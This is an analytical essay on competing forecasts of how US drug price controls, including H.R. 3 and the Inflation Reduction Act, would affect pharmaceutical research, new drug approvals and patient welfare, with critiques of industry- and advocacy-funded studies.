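The estimate of 5 falls to between 1 and 1.5 when converted from market size to revenue. Under Filson's model, the estimate of 2.8 would fall to about 0.7 in the long run. The vaccine estimate is too unstable to use.

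Filson and colleagues also reject the methods behind three of the smaller estimates, by Lichtenberg, by Civan and Maloney, and by Giaccotto and his coauthors. Removing only these three would raise the average to 1.9, so the selection was not slanted in every respect. After all the corrections, the six remaining estimates average 0.7.

One of those six is still doubtful. Philipson and Durie take an elasticity of 1 from Abbott and Vernon's simulation of price cuts of 40 to 50 percent. According to NBER's *The Effect of Price Controls on Pharmaceutical Research* (2005), a summary of the same work, cuts of 5 or 10 percent would have relatively little effect, perhaps 5 percent fewer projects. CBO expects the average price cut across Medicare to be close to that size.

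The easiest error to see is in the timing. In the antiviral brief, Philipson and Durie expect 99 new antivirals from 2022 to 2039 without the bill and 21 fewer with it, which is nearly the full 23 percent effect applied to all 18 years. Because research cuts take time to show up, they assign 81 percent of the loss to the 2030s. But that delay should also make the total loss by 2039 smaller. Their schedule implies that the 2030s lose 17 of the 55 antivirals expected without the bill, a 31 percent loss, which is more than the 23 percent they consider the full effect.

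### The 2023 forecasts for pills

Two years later, Philipson, Ling and Chang (2023) studied the rule that exposes small-molecule drugs to negotiated prices after nine years. PhRMA paid for part of the work. Their paper, *The Impact of Price Setting at 9 Years on Small Molecule Innovation*, covered 92 pills and other small-molecule drugs with American sales above $1 billion in 2021. On average, a drug's main patent expired 12 years after approval, and for 83 percent of the drugs the gap was more than nine years.

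They then compared the present value of a drug's earnings with and without the law, assuming the same earnings every year. They estimated that the law would cut the value of Medicare sales by 13.9 percent. Medicare is 30 percent of the market, so American revenue would fall by 4.2 percent. Including lost revenue from new uses that companies would no longer develop raised the loss to between 6.5 and 8.0 percent. The headline forecast uses the 8.0 percent loss, which at an elasticity of 1.54 means 12.3 percent less research. From a baseline of 32 new small-molecule drugs a year, that is 79 fewer drugs over 20 years, plus 109 fewer new uses for existing drugs.

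In this calculation, earnings stop after year nine, as if Medicare then paid nothing. In fact, companies still sell the drug at the negotiated price. If that price cuts Medicare revenue by 45 percent, close to what CMS reports for the drugs whose prices change in 2027, the loss of American revenue from the original use is 1.9 percent instead of 4.2 percent. The number of missing drugs then falls from 41 to about 19, even with the elasticity of 1.54.

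Some of the paper's other assumptions understate the loss. A drug's sales usually grow over its life, so the years after the ninth are worth more than the paper assumes. The paper also ignores any effect on private insurers' prices. It does count lost new uses, and its estimate of 109 is a rough guess but probably closer to the truth than CBO's implicit zero.

### Forecasts for bills that never passed

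The consultancy Vital Transformation has published the largest forecasts in the debate, mostly for proposals to go further than the 2022 law. *The Impact of IRA Policy Expansion Proposals on the US Biopharma Ecosystem* (Gassull, Bowen and Schulthess, 2023) modeled a plan to let Medicare set prices five years after a drug's approval. The firm announced 237 fewer approvals over ten years and up to 1.1 million lost jobs in its press release, *New Study Projects Devastating Losses to Drug Development, Jobs and Patient Health* (2023). Vital Transformation (2024) later forecast about 134 fewer approvals, mainly of medicines for older people, under a House bill to negotiate prices for up to 50 drugs and extend those prices to private insurance.

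A loss of 237 drugs would be nearly half of what the FDA approves in a decade. Companies already have most of the next ten years' new drugs in human trials, so they would have to abandon a large share of the drugs they have nearly finished for the loss to be that large. CBO expects them to finish nearly all of those drugs.

The file name of the June 2023 report includes the letters WWFH, which match the initials of We Work For Health, a campaign group that the drug industry supports. Hyman and colleagues cite the report as an example of industry-funded and commissioned writing that opposes the law.

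*H.R. 3 and Reference Pricing*, by Vital Transformation, also explains how losses could spread to companies that do not sell anything yet. It forecasts that H.R. 3 would reduce the earnings of affected companies by 62 percent on average. Those companies would then buy fewer small firms and sign fewer partnerships with them, and small firms would develop 61 fewer medicines over ten years, a fall of more than 90 percent. The most optimistic forecast, from Bentley University, is also weakest on how much large companies would cut back on such deals.

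### The authors' reply

Philipson has defended his number against CBO's several times. In National Review's *As Predicted, Patients Are Paying the Price* (2023), he complained that CBO mostly publishes results and not analysis. The complaint was partly fair. CBO had described its model in 2021, but it did not say how much revenue it expected companies to lose under the law until December 2023. Before then, Philipson wrote that a 15 percent loss was close to both his projections and CBO's. That comparison was wrong by a factor of at least five. *The Potentially Larger Than Predicted Impact of the IRA* (Philipson, Ling and colleagues, August 2023), which Gilead partly funded, repeated it.

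He used that 15 percent for a quick check of the forecast. A 15 percent cut in 45 new drugs a year is 6.8 fewer each year, or about 121 over 18 years, which is close to the forecast of 135. But the check leaves out the elasticity of 1.54, which would raise the total to about 187. The check also assumes the full loss starts in the first year.

The best argument on Philipson's side concerns early research. *Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes* says that the law has essentially eliminated the incentive to fund the earliest work on pills for diseases of aging, and that the cuts are hard to see because a lot of money is flowing to later-stage projects. This is plausible, because an investor in a laboratory project has no sunk costs to protect and can switch to a biologic. If it is true, approvals would not fall until the mid-2030s, so current approval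 data can't refute it. The version of CBO's model behind the 13 missing drugs covers preclinical decisions, but it represents the industry as a single average company, so it can't capture investors who leave one kind of drug for another.

Philipson and his coauthors also argue that investors look at a whole class of drugs. When Medicare negotiates the price of one drug, its rivals may have to cut their prices too. The August 2023 paper estimates that by 2029 negotiated drugs and others in their classes will account for 86 percent of Medicare's spending on small-molecule drugs. Prices might come under pressure across that share of spending, but the paper doesn't estimate how far they would fall. CBO did estimate this, and it attributes less than 5 percent of the savings from negotiation to price cuts on rival drugs. In Part D, insurers were already making rival drugs compete on price before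 the law, which leaves less room for further cuts.

His last argument was that the losses had already begun. By January 2023 he counted at least three drugs that companies had dropped, citing the law among their reasons. He extrapolated this to nine a year, and the August paper extrapolated it to 162 over 18 years. He argued that executives weren't bluffing, because misleading investors is a crime. But by his own figure, nine in ten drug candidates fail, so nine dropped programs a year would mean about one missing drug a year, if companies would have continued all nine without the law. His article also listed brensocatib, a treatment for the lung disease bronchiectasis, among the programs that companies were expected to end. Insmed continued developing it, and the FDA approved it in August 2025.

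### The forecast of almost no loss

Fred Ledley's group at Bentley University, which includes Hyman, reached the opposite conclusion from Philipson's by separating large companies from small ones. Between 2000 and 2018, research spending rose and fell with revenue at 78 large companies, but the group found no such relationship at about 1,300 small ones. The small companies sponsor around 60 percent of clinical trials for new drugs, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, and produced 40 percent of new approvals in the five years before the study.

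The group built these findings into a model of drug development. When revenue falls, large companies start fewer trials and fill the gaps by licensing or buying drugs from small companies, which carry on as before. In the model, a revenue loss of up to 10 percent has little or no effect on approvals. Hyman and colleagues put the elasticity from this work at 0.084, a third of the low end of Filson and colleagues' range.

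The model is a useful correction to the Chicago and CBO forecasts, which treat the industry as if large companies did everything. Its weakness is its assumption about small companies. Most of them have no products, so they fund their research with money from investors, who hope that a larger company will buy the drug or that it will sell well. A price control makes both outcomes less valuable. That these companies' research spending doesn't depend on current sales is no evidence of what investors would do if they expected lower prices. Vital Transformation assumes that large companies would cut their dealmaking drastically, while the Bentley group assumes that they would maintain it.

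The group recognized the problem and looked for a link between drug prices and the money that biotechnology companies raised from 2000 to 2020. They found none, but did find a strong link with the general stock market. Drug prices rose in almost every one of those years, however, so the data contain no large price cut for investors to react to. The study also tracks a whole industry over time, a kind of comparison that Filson and colleagues consider unreliable when it supports the industry's case.

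### Does funding predict the forecast?

A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favorable results, though their methods were not obviously worse by the usual standards. A forecast leaves more room for a sponsor's influence than a clinical trial does, because the forecaster chooses the inputs and the outcome won't be known for decades.

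The drug price forecasts fit this pattern at first glance. The forecasts that received money from Gilead or PhRMA predict large losses. Hyman and colleagues, who predict hardly any, had grants from the West Health Policy Center, part of an organization that campaigns for lower drug prices, and thank a member of its staff for comments on the project. The biotechnology trade association BIO nevertheless reported with approval that members of Congress who wrote to CBO had described the forecasts of 135 and 139 missing drugs as independent analyses.

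Funding doesn't fully explain the larger forecasts, though. Ledley has also received research funding from the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies support. The 0.23 elasticity came partly from an institute that has received Pfizer money. Filson and colleagues' center takes industry donations, yet the top of their range is slightly below the Chicago average of 1.54. Philipson held his view before Gilead paid for any of these briefs. He was acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers in December 2019, when the White House published the council's estimate that H.R. 3 could prevent up to 100 new drugs in a decade, while CBO expected 8 to 15. The council valued the lost health at up to $1 trillion a year and accused CBO of hiding its method.

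Funders may choose economists who already agree with them. If so, published forecasts will still lean toward whoever pays for the most of them, but disclosure alone can't settle whether a forecast is wrong. The Chicago forecast is too high because it leaves Acemoglu and Linn's estimate unconverted and applies the full loss from the first year, which are mistakes regardless of who paid for it.

Governments have interests too. While the council was attacking H.R. 3 for tying American prices to foreign ones, the same administration was proposing its own foreign price index for drugs in Medicare Part B. In May 2026, with Donald Trump president again, the White House presented its most-favored-nation policy in *Savings from Most-Favored-Nation Drug Pricing Policy* (2026). H.R. 3 would have covered private insurance, while the most-favored-nation agreements signed so far mainly cover Medicaid,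 and this difference justifies different forecasts. Philipson has been more consistent than the White House, arguing against H.R. 3 and now against most-favored-nation pricing.

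## What the missing drugs would have been worth

Even if forecasters agreed on the number of missing drugs, that number would not show how much patients had lost. The FDA approves a drug if it is safe and works, whether or not it works better than what doctors already prescribe. Deshmukh (2024), in *Redefining Innovation for Pharmaceutical Regulation*, points out that the agency has no authority to consider a drug's value or the need for it. Yet in a 2013 review that Deshmukh cites, half of the studies measured drug innovation by counting FDA approvals, and only a third looked at therapeutic value.

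### The average drug and the marginal drug

The marginal drug, the one companies drop when revenue falls a little, can be worth far less than the average drug. Suppose four drugs are worth $100 billion, $50 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion to patients, an average of $40 billion. If a price control removes only the last one, patients lose $2 billion, and a forecaster who used the average would overstate the loss twentyfold.

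Companies choose which drugs to develop by expected profit, so the marginal drugs, the first they would drop, are the least profitable but not always the least useful. The case that marginal drugs are worth less comes mostly from Medicare Part D. The extra biotechnology products that followed it were mostly for diseases that already had several treatments, and *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* found no increase in products for rare diseases or in those the FDA had selected for faster review. In *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2022) counted how often earlier drugs had used the same scientific approach as each drug in trials. They found that the additional research went heavily to follow-on drugs, which use familiar approaches, though Healthcare Economist (2025) notes that some of these drugs combined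 those approaches in new ways. If this pattern holds, lower revenue should mostly reduce the number of follow-on drugs.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a follow-on drug can be better than the original. Lipitor, for years the world's best-selling drug, was the fifth statin on the American market. Novel drugs also take longer to develop, and Adams cites an earlier version of the Dranove study in which development of the most novel drugs did respond to Part D, but only after many years.

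*Developing Novel Drugs* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2017) measures novelty by how much a drug's chemical structure differs from those of earlier drugs. Novel candidates fail more often, but those that succeed are more effective and earn more. When Part D made companies richer, they developed more of these novel drugs. This result doesn't flatly contradict Dranove and colleagues, since a new molecule can act in a familiar way, but it suggests that companies pay for their riskiest projects partly out of current earnings, which a price control on existing drugs would reduce.

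Counting missing drugs also gives little weight to risky projects, because few of them would have succeeded. Suppose a price control makes companies cancel ten follow-on projects with a 50 percent chance of success and ten novel ones with a 10 percent chance. On average, that means five fewer follow-on drugs and one fewer novel drug. If each follow-on drug is worth $2 billion and the novel one $30 billion, the novel drug accounts for three quarters of the lost value.

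### Rules aimed at top sellers

H.R. 3 and the 2022 law take revenue from the drugs that cost the most, and opponents argue that these are the most useful. *Added Therapeutic Benefit of Top-Selling Brand-name Drugs in Medicare* (2023) tested that claim on the 50 drugs on which Medicare spent most in 2020, using ratings by the agencies that assess new drugs in Canada, France and Germany. Of the 49 drugs with a rating, 27 offered little or no benefit over existing treatments, even by each drug's best rating in any country.

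However, those 27 drugs accounted for only 35 percent of Medicare's net spending on the 50. Most were cheap and widely used, with a median cost of $992 per patient per year, compared with $32,287 for the drugs with high added benefit. So opponents are right that most of the money goes to useful drugs, although more than half of the top sellers add little benefit.

But a company that expected $10 billion in revenue from a promising drug will still develop it if a price control cuts that to $8 billion. The projects at risk are those with a small chance of becoming top sellers, and nobody has measured how useful those drugs would have been.

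### From research dollars to life-years

Philipson and Durie forecast that, over ten years, H.R. 3 would lead to the loss of 20 times as many life-years as Americans had lost to COVID-19 at the time of the forecast. A life-year is one additional year of life for one person.

In their brief on antiviral drugs, Philipson and Durie assume that one life-year is lost for every $2,000 cut from research. They estimate that the Build Back Better Act would reduce antiviral research by $165 billion, so Americans would lose 82.4 million life-years, 7.7 times the 10.7 million they attribute to COVID-19 up to November 2021. For all drugs, Philipson wrote in The Hill, the bill would remove $663 billion of research and 331.5 million life-years, again one for every $2,000.

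The $2,000 figure comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' 2019 analysis of H.R. 3. In the White House's *House Drug Pricing Bill Could Keep 100 Lifesaving Drugs from American Patients*, the council converted $75 billion to $200 billion of lost research into 37.5 million to 100 million life-years and valued each at $100,000, for a loss of up to $1 trillion a year.

The number of missing drugs plays no part in this conversion. The antiviral brief gives two estimates, 21 and 43 missing drugs, and the same 82.4 million life-years for both. Anyone who accepts the total must accept the forecast of lost research, which was too high, and several further assumptions:

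- The cancelled research would have been as productive as the average dollar of research.
- A life-year will still cost $2,000 in 2039. Philipson and Durie raise the cost of developing a drug by 2 percent a year but leave this figure alone.
- The missing drugs never arrive. Yet the same brief describes the effect as a delay of up to six years, and patients who get a drug six years late lose only part of its benefit.
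- A life-year lost decades from now counts as much as one that COVID-19 took in 2021.

The brief also contains a more direct estimate for HIV drugs. Between 1996 and 2019, the life expectancy of a newly infected person rose by 14.9 years. Philipson and Durie multiply this by the 1.2 million Americans living with HIV and divide by the 30 drugs approved over the period, which gives about 594,000 life-years per drug. The $2,000 rule implies that each of the 21 missing antivirals would have added 3.9 million life-years, more than six times as many as an HIV drug, even though HIV treatment is one of the great successes of modern medicine.

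Even 594,000 is an average, and the next HIV drug may add much less. Philipson and Durie cite one study that attributes a gain of 13.4 years to drugs introduced between 1993 and 2001, which would leave little for later drugs to add. Another study they cite finds a gain of 15.3 years between 2000 and 2007, so the timing of the gains is in dispute.

Other forecasters have valued specific drugs instead, so they have to choose which ones. Scherer (2009), in *Price Controls And Global Pharmaceutical Progress*, criticized a forecast by Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues partly because the drugs they picked were neither the most innovative nor the most likely to be lost.

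CBO makes no such conversion, because its model doesn't include the value of new drugs. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that CBO was cautious about H.R. 3 in 2019 because patients would use more of today's drugs but have fewer new ones later. CBO could not tell which effect on health would be larger.

### What patients gain from cheaper drugs

*Policy options for the drug pricing conundrum* (Ho and Pakes, 2025) cites a large study of people with diabetes, heart disease or high blood pressure. Those who skipped medication because of cost had 8 to 18 percent higher mortality from their disease. Lower prices might prevent some of those deaths, though probably fewer than the comparison suggests, because people who can't pay for drugs often have other problems that shorten their lives. Taking medicines also reduces other medical spending. The Congressional Budget Office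 (2024) assumes that a 1 percent fall in prescription drug use raises that spending by about a fifth of 1 percent.

It is uncertain how much more medication people would take if they paid less for it. In one study that Ho and Pakes cite, a 10 percent lower price to the patient raised use by 0.15 to 1.6 percent in seven of eight types of medication and not at all in the eighth. Other estimates are several times higher. These effects depend on the patient's share of the price, so a discount that goes entirely to the insurer doesn't lower what patients pay at the pharmacy. The 2022 law's annual cap on patients' costs probably improves access more than its price negotiation does.

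Santerre and Vernon (2005), in *Assessing Consumer Gains from a Drug Price Control Policy in the U.S.*, tried to weigh this gain against the missing drugs. Using American data for 1960 to 2000, they estimated that a 10 percent lower price to patients raised drug use by 4.8 percent. They simulated a law that stopped drug prices from rising faster than inflation between 1981 and 2000. The additional drugs people would have bought were worth $206 billion, or $319 billion with 7 percent annual interest up to the end of 2000. These figures exclude the money people would have saved on drugs they bought anyway. Insurance makes people buy drugs they value at less than the full price, and correcting for that reduced the gain to $149 billion.

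An earlier study by the same two economists and Carmelo Giaccotto estimated that this law would have prevented 38 percent of new drugs, or 198 of the 520 approved. The price control would have done net harm if the missing drugs were worth more than $1.6 billion each on average ($319 billion divided by 198).

At $100,000 per life-year, $1.6 billion is worth only 16,000 life-years. Santerre and Vernon used Frank Lichtenberg's estimate that drug research between 1960 and 1997 produced one life-year for every $1,345, and concluded that the harm would have been 62 to 68 times the gain. That implies about a million life-years per missing drug. Their result has the same weakness as the $2,000 rule, because it assumes the lost research would have been as productive as the average. They also added interest to the access gain but didn't discount life-years that patients would have gained long after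 2000. Still, their conclusion would reverse only if correcting these errors cut the value of a missing drug by more than 98 percent, and a law that removed 38 percent of new drugs would remove many that weren't marginal.

The estimate of 198 missing drugs is the weaker part of the comparison because it comes from a study that followed the whole industry over time, a method that Filson and colleagues reject. If a tenth as many drugs were missing, each would have to be worth $16 billion, or 160,000 life-years, to break even, and marginal drugs might well be worth less than that.

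### A single international price

Ho and Pakes also compare the benefits of new drugs with the cost of research. American life expectancy rose by 1.32 years per decade between 1990 and 2015, and they attribute 0.46 years of that gain to drugs. They multiply 0.46 by 48.9 million births in a decade and $100,000 per life-year, then add gains for immigrants and better health among Medicare patients. The total is just over $3 trillion per decade, about four times the $747 billion that American companies spent on drug research between 2011 and 2021. They write that the ratio is still 4 or more when government research is included, but adding their own figure of $187 billion for that research lowers it to 3.3.

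This is an average. If the research a price cut removes is only a quarter as productive as the rest, it barely pays for itself.

Like CBO, Ho and Pakes expect the 2022 law to have little effect on research, but they worry about extending it. They calculate that if Medicare paid Canadian prices for every drug and eight states imported drugs from Canada, American drug revenue would fall by 16 percent and companies' profit margins by almost 20 percent. They seem to have made an arithmetic mistake. American prices are 2.76 times Canadian ones, so a buyer who switched would pay 36 percent of the old price and save 64 percent, but they use 36 percent as the saving. With 64 percent, revenue falls by about 28 percent and, by their method, profit margins fall by about 39 percent, which makes their worry better founded.

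Their alternative is to spread the cost of research across rich countries. They calculate what would happen if each brand-name drug had one price across the 21 countries with at least $50,000 of output per person and companies' total revenue stayed the same. Americans would pay 46 cents for every dollar they pay now. Prices would rise by 28 percent in Canada, 48 percent in Germany and 97 percent in France, double in Britain, almost triple in Spain and more than triple in South Korea.

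Because companies would earn as much as before, American patients would gain access without any loss of new drugs. Some of the lost access would move abroad, where higher prices would make some patients or health services buy less. Ho and Pakes concede that many countries would have to find other ways to provide basic care.

No government would volunteer to pay more for drugs, so they propose that the United States threaten to exclude companies from Medicare unless they charge Europe more. They calculate that ten large companies would have to raise European prices by an average of just over 100 percent to earn as much revenue there as from Medicare. The increase would pay for an 18 percent cut in American prices for the same drugs. They call these calculations very rough. European governments could also turn to other suppliers.

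### When the same loss is worth accepting

Most price controls do reduce companies' revenue, so they bring access now at the cost of new drugs later. If $A$ is the yearly access gain, $m_t$ the number of drugs missing in year $t$, $V$ the value of each and $r$ the discount rate, the net benefit is

$$\sum_t \frac{A - m_t V}{(1+r)^t}$$

This calculation uses the 2, 23 and 34 missing drugs that CBO's model gave for the first three decades of a policy like H.R. 3, and places each decade's loss in its middle year. The value $V$ is what a drug is worth to patients over its whole life, minus the cost of developing and making it. The access gain is invented, but $10 billion a year is close to the average in Santerre and Vernon's simulation. Each row after the first changes one number.

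| Value of each missing drug | Access gain per year | Discount rate | Total gain | Total loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $10 billion | 3% | $196 billion | $229 billion | −$33 billion |
| $3 billion | $10 billion | 3% | $196 billion | $98 billion | +$98 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 3% | $196 billion | $655 billion | −$459 billion |
| $7 billion | $20 billion | 3% | $392 billion | $229 billion | +$163 billion |
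| $7 billion | $10 billion | 7% | $124 billion | $112 billion | +$12 billion |

A higher discount rate favors the price control because patients gain access from the first year, while most of the missing drugs would have arrived after the tenth. But the discount rate matters less than the value of the drugs. The policy breaks even if each missing drug is worth $6 billion at a 3 percent rate, or $7.7 billion at 7 percent. If each missing drug were as valuable as the average HIV drug, about $59 billion at $100,000 per life-year, the access gain would have to be nearly $100 billion a year to make up for the loss.

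Ending the calculation after thirty years also favors the price control, because the loss of drugs is largest in the third decade and would continue after it. If the access gain and the third decade's rate of loss both continued indefinitely, the last row would change from a gain of $12 billion to a loss of $14 billion.

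## What happened to drug research after the 2022 law

Drug companies have had more than four years to react to the Inflation Reduction Act, but Medicare's first negotiated prices took effect only in January 2026. The studies published so far use data from 2025 or earlier, when companies were reacting to prices that had not yet taken effect. Researchers have therefore looked at decisions that companies and investors make long before a drug earns anything, such as how much to spend on research and which trials to start. Researchers with funding from supporters of lower drug prices have mostly found growth, while those with industry funding have found steep declines.

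### Research spending

The law affects nearly every large drug company, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Frank and Graham (2025), instead compares large drug companies that depend heavily on Medicare with those that depend on it less. Frank and Graham estimated the share of each company's 2019 sales that came from Medicare, which averaged 23 percent. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether research grew more or less at companies with high shares, using data from January 2017 to December 2024. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices, helped pay for the work.

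Research spending averaged about 20 percent of revenue. After the law, a company with 28 percent of its sales from Medicare (the 75th percentile) raised that share by 1.1 percentage points more than a company with 17 percent (the 25th). The difference is 2.1 points if research spending includes payments to other companies for unfinished drugs. Neither difference is statistically significant. Frank and Graham also used the logarithm of research spending, without dividing by revenue. On that measure, the company more dependent on Medicare raised its spending by about 8 percent relative to the other, which is statistically significant.

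The second measure is better, because the first, research as a share of revenue, rises when a company's revenue falls and its research budget stays the same. But a few companies could account for the 8 percent, because the sample is small and Frank and Graham give larger companies more weight. The most valuable company in the sample is Eli Lilly, which greatly increased its research in these years as sales of its diabetes and obesity drugs rose sharply. If Lilly had an above-average Medicare share in 2019, which is likely for a company selling so many diabetes drugs, its increased research would look like an effect of the law.

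The design also can't detect a change common to all the companies. If they had all cut research by 5 percent because of the law, Frank and Graham would have found no effect. The study covers only large companies, which can pay for research from current sales.

Frank and Graham suggest several reasons why the law might not have reduced research. Companies may expect the cap on patients' costs to raise their revenue by as much as negotiation lowers it. Similarly, in China, lower prices came with wider insurance coverage, and Liu and colleagues found an increase in trials, especially of the more novel drugs. Medicare also negotiates only high-spending drugs, so the law may not affect many projects that are close to break-even. Companies may also shift money toward new drugs because the law takes revenue mainly from old ones. Frank and Graham cite evidence that companies facing new competition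 have previously moved money from marketing existing products to research.

Industry statements are little help in choosing between these explanations. PhRMA told a federal court in 2023 that the law would drastically slow innovation, but it was suing the government and had reason to exaggerate the damage. Executives have reason to play down the damage when they talk to shareholders. In late 2024, AstraZeneca's chief financial officer told investors that the law's impact "will be manageable", and Sanofi's chief executive expected no meaningful effect on the company's products.

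Fred Ledley's group at Bentley University, which had earlier forecast almost no loss of drugs, compared the six quarters after the law with the six before it. According to *New Study Shatters Pharma's Claims About IRA*, a press release from Patients For Affordable Drugs, which campaigns for lower prices, research spending at 134 companies rose 17 percent, from $211 billion to over $247 billion. Inflation between the two periods was roughly 8 percent, which accounts for about half of the increase.

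*The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact on Pharmaceutical Innovation*, the group's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, is more cautious than the press release. The researchers write that the changes "are not necessarily a response to the IRA." The period included the aftermath of the pandemic. Companies were also about to lose patents on products that bring in as much as $183 billion a year, which gave them a strong reason to look for replacements whatever Medicare did. The expiring patents probably explain much of the rise in acquisitions, which was concentrated in companies with a lead product in phase 2 or phase 3, since those drugs can reach the market before the patents expire. The West Health Policy Center, which had also funded the group's forecast, was one of the two funders of this work.

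The results for investment and licensing are less clear. According to the abstract of *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), the journal version, biotechnology investment and drug licensing both increased. In the INET article, equity investment was essentially unchanged and the number of license agreements fell. The two accounts may use different measures, such as dollars in one and the number of deals in the other.

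Total spending is also a poor measure of any early effect, because much of it goes to late trials that companies had already begun. In 2021, CBO used average trial costs of $25 million for phase 1, $59 million for phase 2 and $255 million for phase 3. If 60 percent of drugs move on from phase 1 and 40 percent from phase 2, phase 1 accounts for about a fifth of trial spending. If companies stopped half of their phase 1 trials, trial spending would at first fall by about a tenth, and higher phase 3 costs could easily offset that.

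*IRA price reductions to have little impact on future innovation, analysis finds* (Myshko, 2026) summarizes a second study by Ledley's group, published in January 2026. The study covers 11 companies that make 21 of the negotiated drugs. U.S. sales of those drugs brought in $261 billion between 2019 and 2023, about 10 percent of the companies' $2.5 trillion in revenue. Discounted to the year of approval, the profit margins on the drugs were 2.3 to 4.4 times the average cost of developing a drug plus a normal return. Ledley concludes that companies have probably earned back their investment by the time Medicare negotiates.

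That is a fair point about those 21 drugs, but they are the industry's biggest successes. Suppose a company launches ten drugs at a cost of $2 billion each, including failed projects. Two earn $8 billion each and the rest earn $750 million each, so the company takes in $22 billion on a cost of $20 billion. The two best sellers have earned four times their cost. But if a price control took a quarter of their earnings, the company would take in only $18 billion and lose money overall. To find out whether the law discourages research, Ledley's group would need to know what companies expected from projects before they knew which would succeed.

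### Venture capital

In March 2024, Vogel, Conti and Chandra proposed in *Biopharma Venture Capital And The Inflation Reduction Act* that venture capital be watched for early signs of the law's effect, because most small drug companies depend on investors' money. Companies with venture backing originate more than half of new drugs, and investors can change course much faster than laboratories can. Approvals are too slow a measure. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, a five-year high, but companies had spent the money on them years before Congress passed the law. Conti told the Senate Finance Committee in September 2024 that the three had found little evidence of a meaningful decrease in venture investment.

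Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*, set out to rebut that testimony. They work for or with Vital Transformation, the consultancy behind the largest forecasts of missing drugs. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) describes the analysis as industry-funded. They argue that industry-wide totals hide what is happening to small companies and small-molecule drugs. Their data cover US companies worth up to $2 billion. They identified each company's leading drug candidate, kept the 161 in phase 1 or 2, and traced 619 investments in them between January 2018 and August 2024.

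Investment in small-molecule candidates fell 68 percent, from a peak of $2 billion before the law to $640 million in 2024. Investment in biologics reached $6.5 billion, ten times as much. Both figures are fragile, though they have become the best-known evidence that the law shifts investment away from pills.

The comparison starts from the peak of the pandemic boom in biotechnology, so almost any later year would show a fall. The 2024 figure also appears to cover only January to June. If investment continued at the same rate for the rest of the year, the total would be about $1.3 billion and the fall 36 percent. Meanwhile, Schulthess and colleagues attribute the growth in biologics to three investments of more than $1 billion each. Their definition of investment includes acquisitions and licensing deals as well as venture capital, and a few large purchases can outweigh all the others in a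 sample this small.

A more serious problem is that Schulthess and colleagues' own data undercut their argument against other causes. They reason that if the economic downturn explained the fall, investment in biologics would have fallen too. The median investment in biologics did fall after the law's introduction, and that result is statistically more certain than the one for small molecules. For drugs against diseases of old age, the median fell by only about 7 percent more for small molecules than for biologics. Elsewhere in the paper, they report no significant change in the median for biologics, which contradicts their earlier result.

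They also report that for diseases whose patients are mostly over 65, the median amount invested per disease fell 74 percent, from $175 million to $45 million. These amounts are totals for two periods, the earlier about 45 months long and the later 35, so the median monthly investment fell 67 percent. Total investment in these diseases fell from $10.3 billion to $5.6 billion, a drop of about 30 percent in the monthly average. Without kidney transplant rejection, where one of the three very large deals took place, the monthly average fell 45 percent. So investment fell, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which deals are counted.

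The best test in the paper compares small-molecule drugs for older and younger patients, since a Medicare price rule should hurt drugs for older patients more. After the law, investments shrank significantly for diseases in which more than 59 percent of patients are over 65, and did not change significantly for the others. This fits the idea that the law discouraged investors. But the first result barely passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0488, with a limit of 0.05), and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. In a further regression on only 77 investments, Schulthess and colleagues moved the cutoff to 63 percent without explaining why.

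Stable venture investment may also hide an effect of the law. Vogel and colleagues, quoted by Schulthess and colleagues, note that venture funds will invest the money they have already raised even if they now expect lower returns. If the law made investors reluctant, the effect on companies could therefore take several years to appear, as the older funds ran down. Biopharmaceutical venture funds raised $21 billion in 2023, down from a peak of $31 billion in 2021. Higher interest rates could also explain this drop. The Federal Reserve raised rates 11 times between March 2022 and July 2023, and Hyman and colleagues had found that biotechnology financing follows the stock market.

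Kim, Jones and Kang interviewed 16 American investors between July and November 2025 for *Investor perceptions and decision-making under prescription drug pricing reform*. The investors said they now included the law's price risk when valuing companies, required higher returns, and preferred biologics and companies whose technology could serve several diseases. Some were moving early trials abroad to save money and time. Kim and colleagues conclude that investors see the law as something to adapt to, not as a deterrent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the higher required returns, because an investor who demands a higher return turns down some projects that would have qualified before, though 16 interviews can't show how many.

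### Trials of approved drugs

The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research organization that drug companies support, has published the most-cited evidence of harm. Its staff used Trialtrove, a commercial database of registered trials, to count new phase 1 to 3 trials of approved drugs. The theory that the law would discourage these trials is sound, because a small-molecule drug faces a negotiated price about nine years after approval, and in cancer, 46 percent of additional uses for recent small-molecule drugs were approved at least seven years after the first.

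The first of these studies, *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025), found that industry-funded trials fell from 136 a month before August 2022 to 84 a month in the two years after it, a drop of 38 percent. The number of trials was already falling by half a trial a month before the law. After extending that trend, the study found that the law coincided with an immediate drop of 11 trials and a further decline of 0.9 a month. For comparison, it looked at government-funded trials, which the law shouldn't affect, and found no significant change when the law passed.

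Government-funded trials, the comparison group, nevertheless fell from 18.4 to 12.4 a month, a 32 percent decline that was nearly as large as the industry's. The estimated drop at the law's passage was 2.5 government trials a month, or 14 percent of the earlier average, compared with 11 trials, or 8 percent, for the industry. The government drop isn't statistically significant, because there are so few government trials that chance could produce it. The researchers therefore had too little data to establish when the decline happened.

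A second calculation in the same study compares the two groups and estimates that the law reduced industry trials by 27.5 a month. Because it compares numbers of trials instead of percentages, it would show a large effect even if the law had none. If both groups had fallen by a third, the industry would have lost 45 trials a month and the government 6, and the calculation would have counted the difference of 39 as the law's effect.

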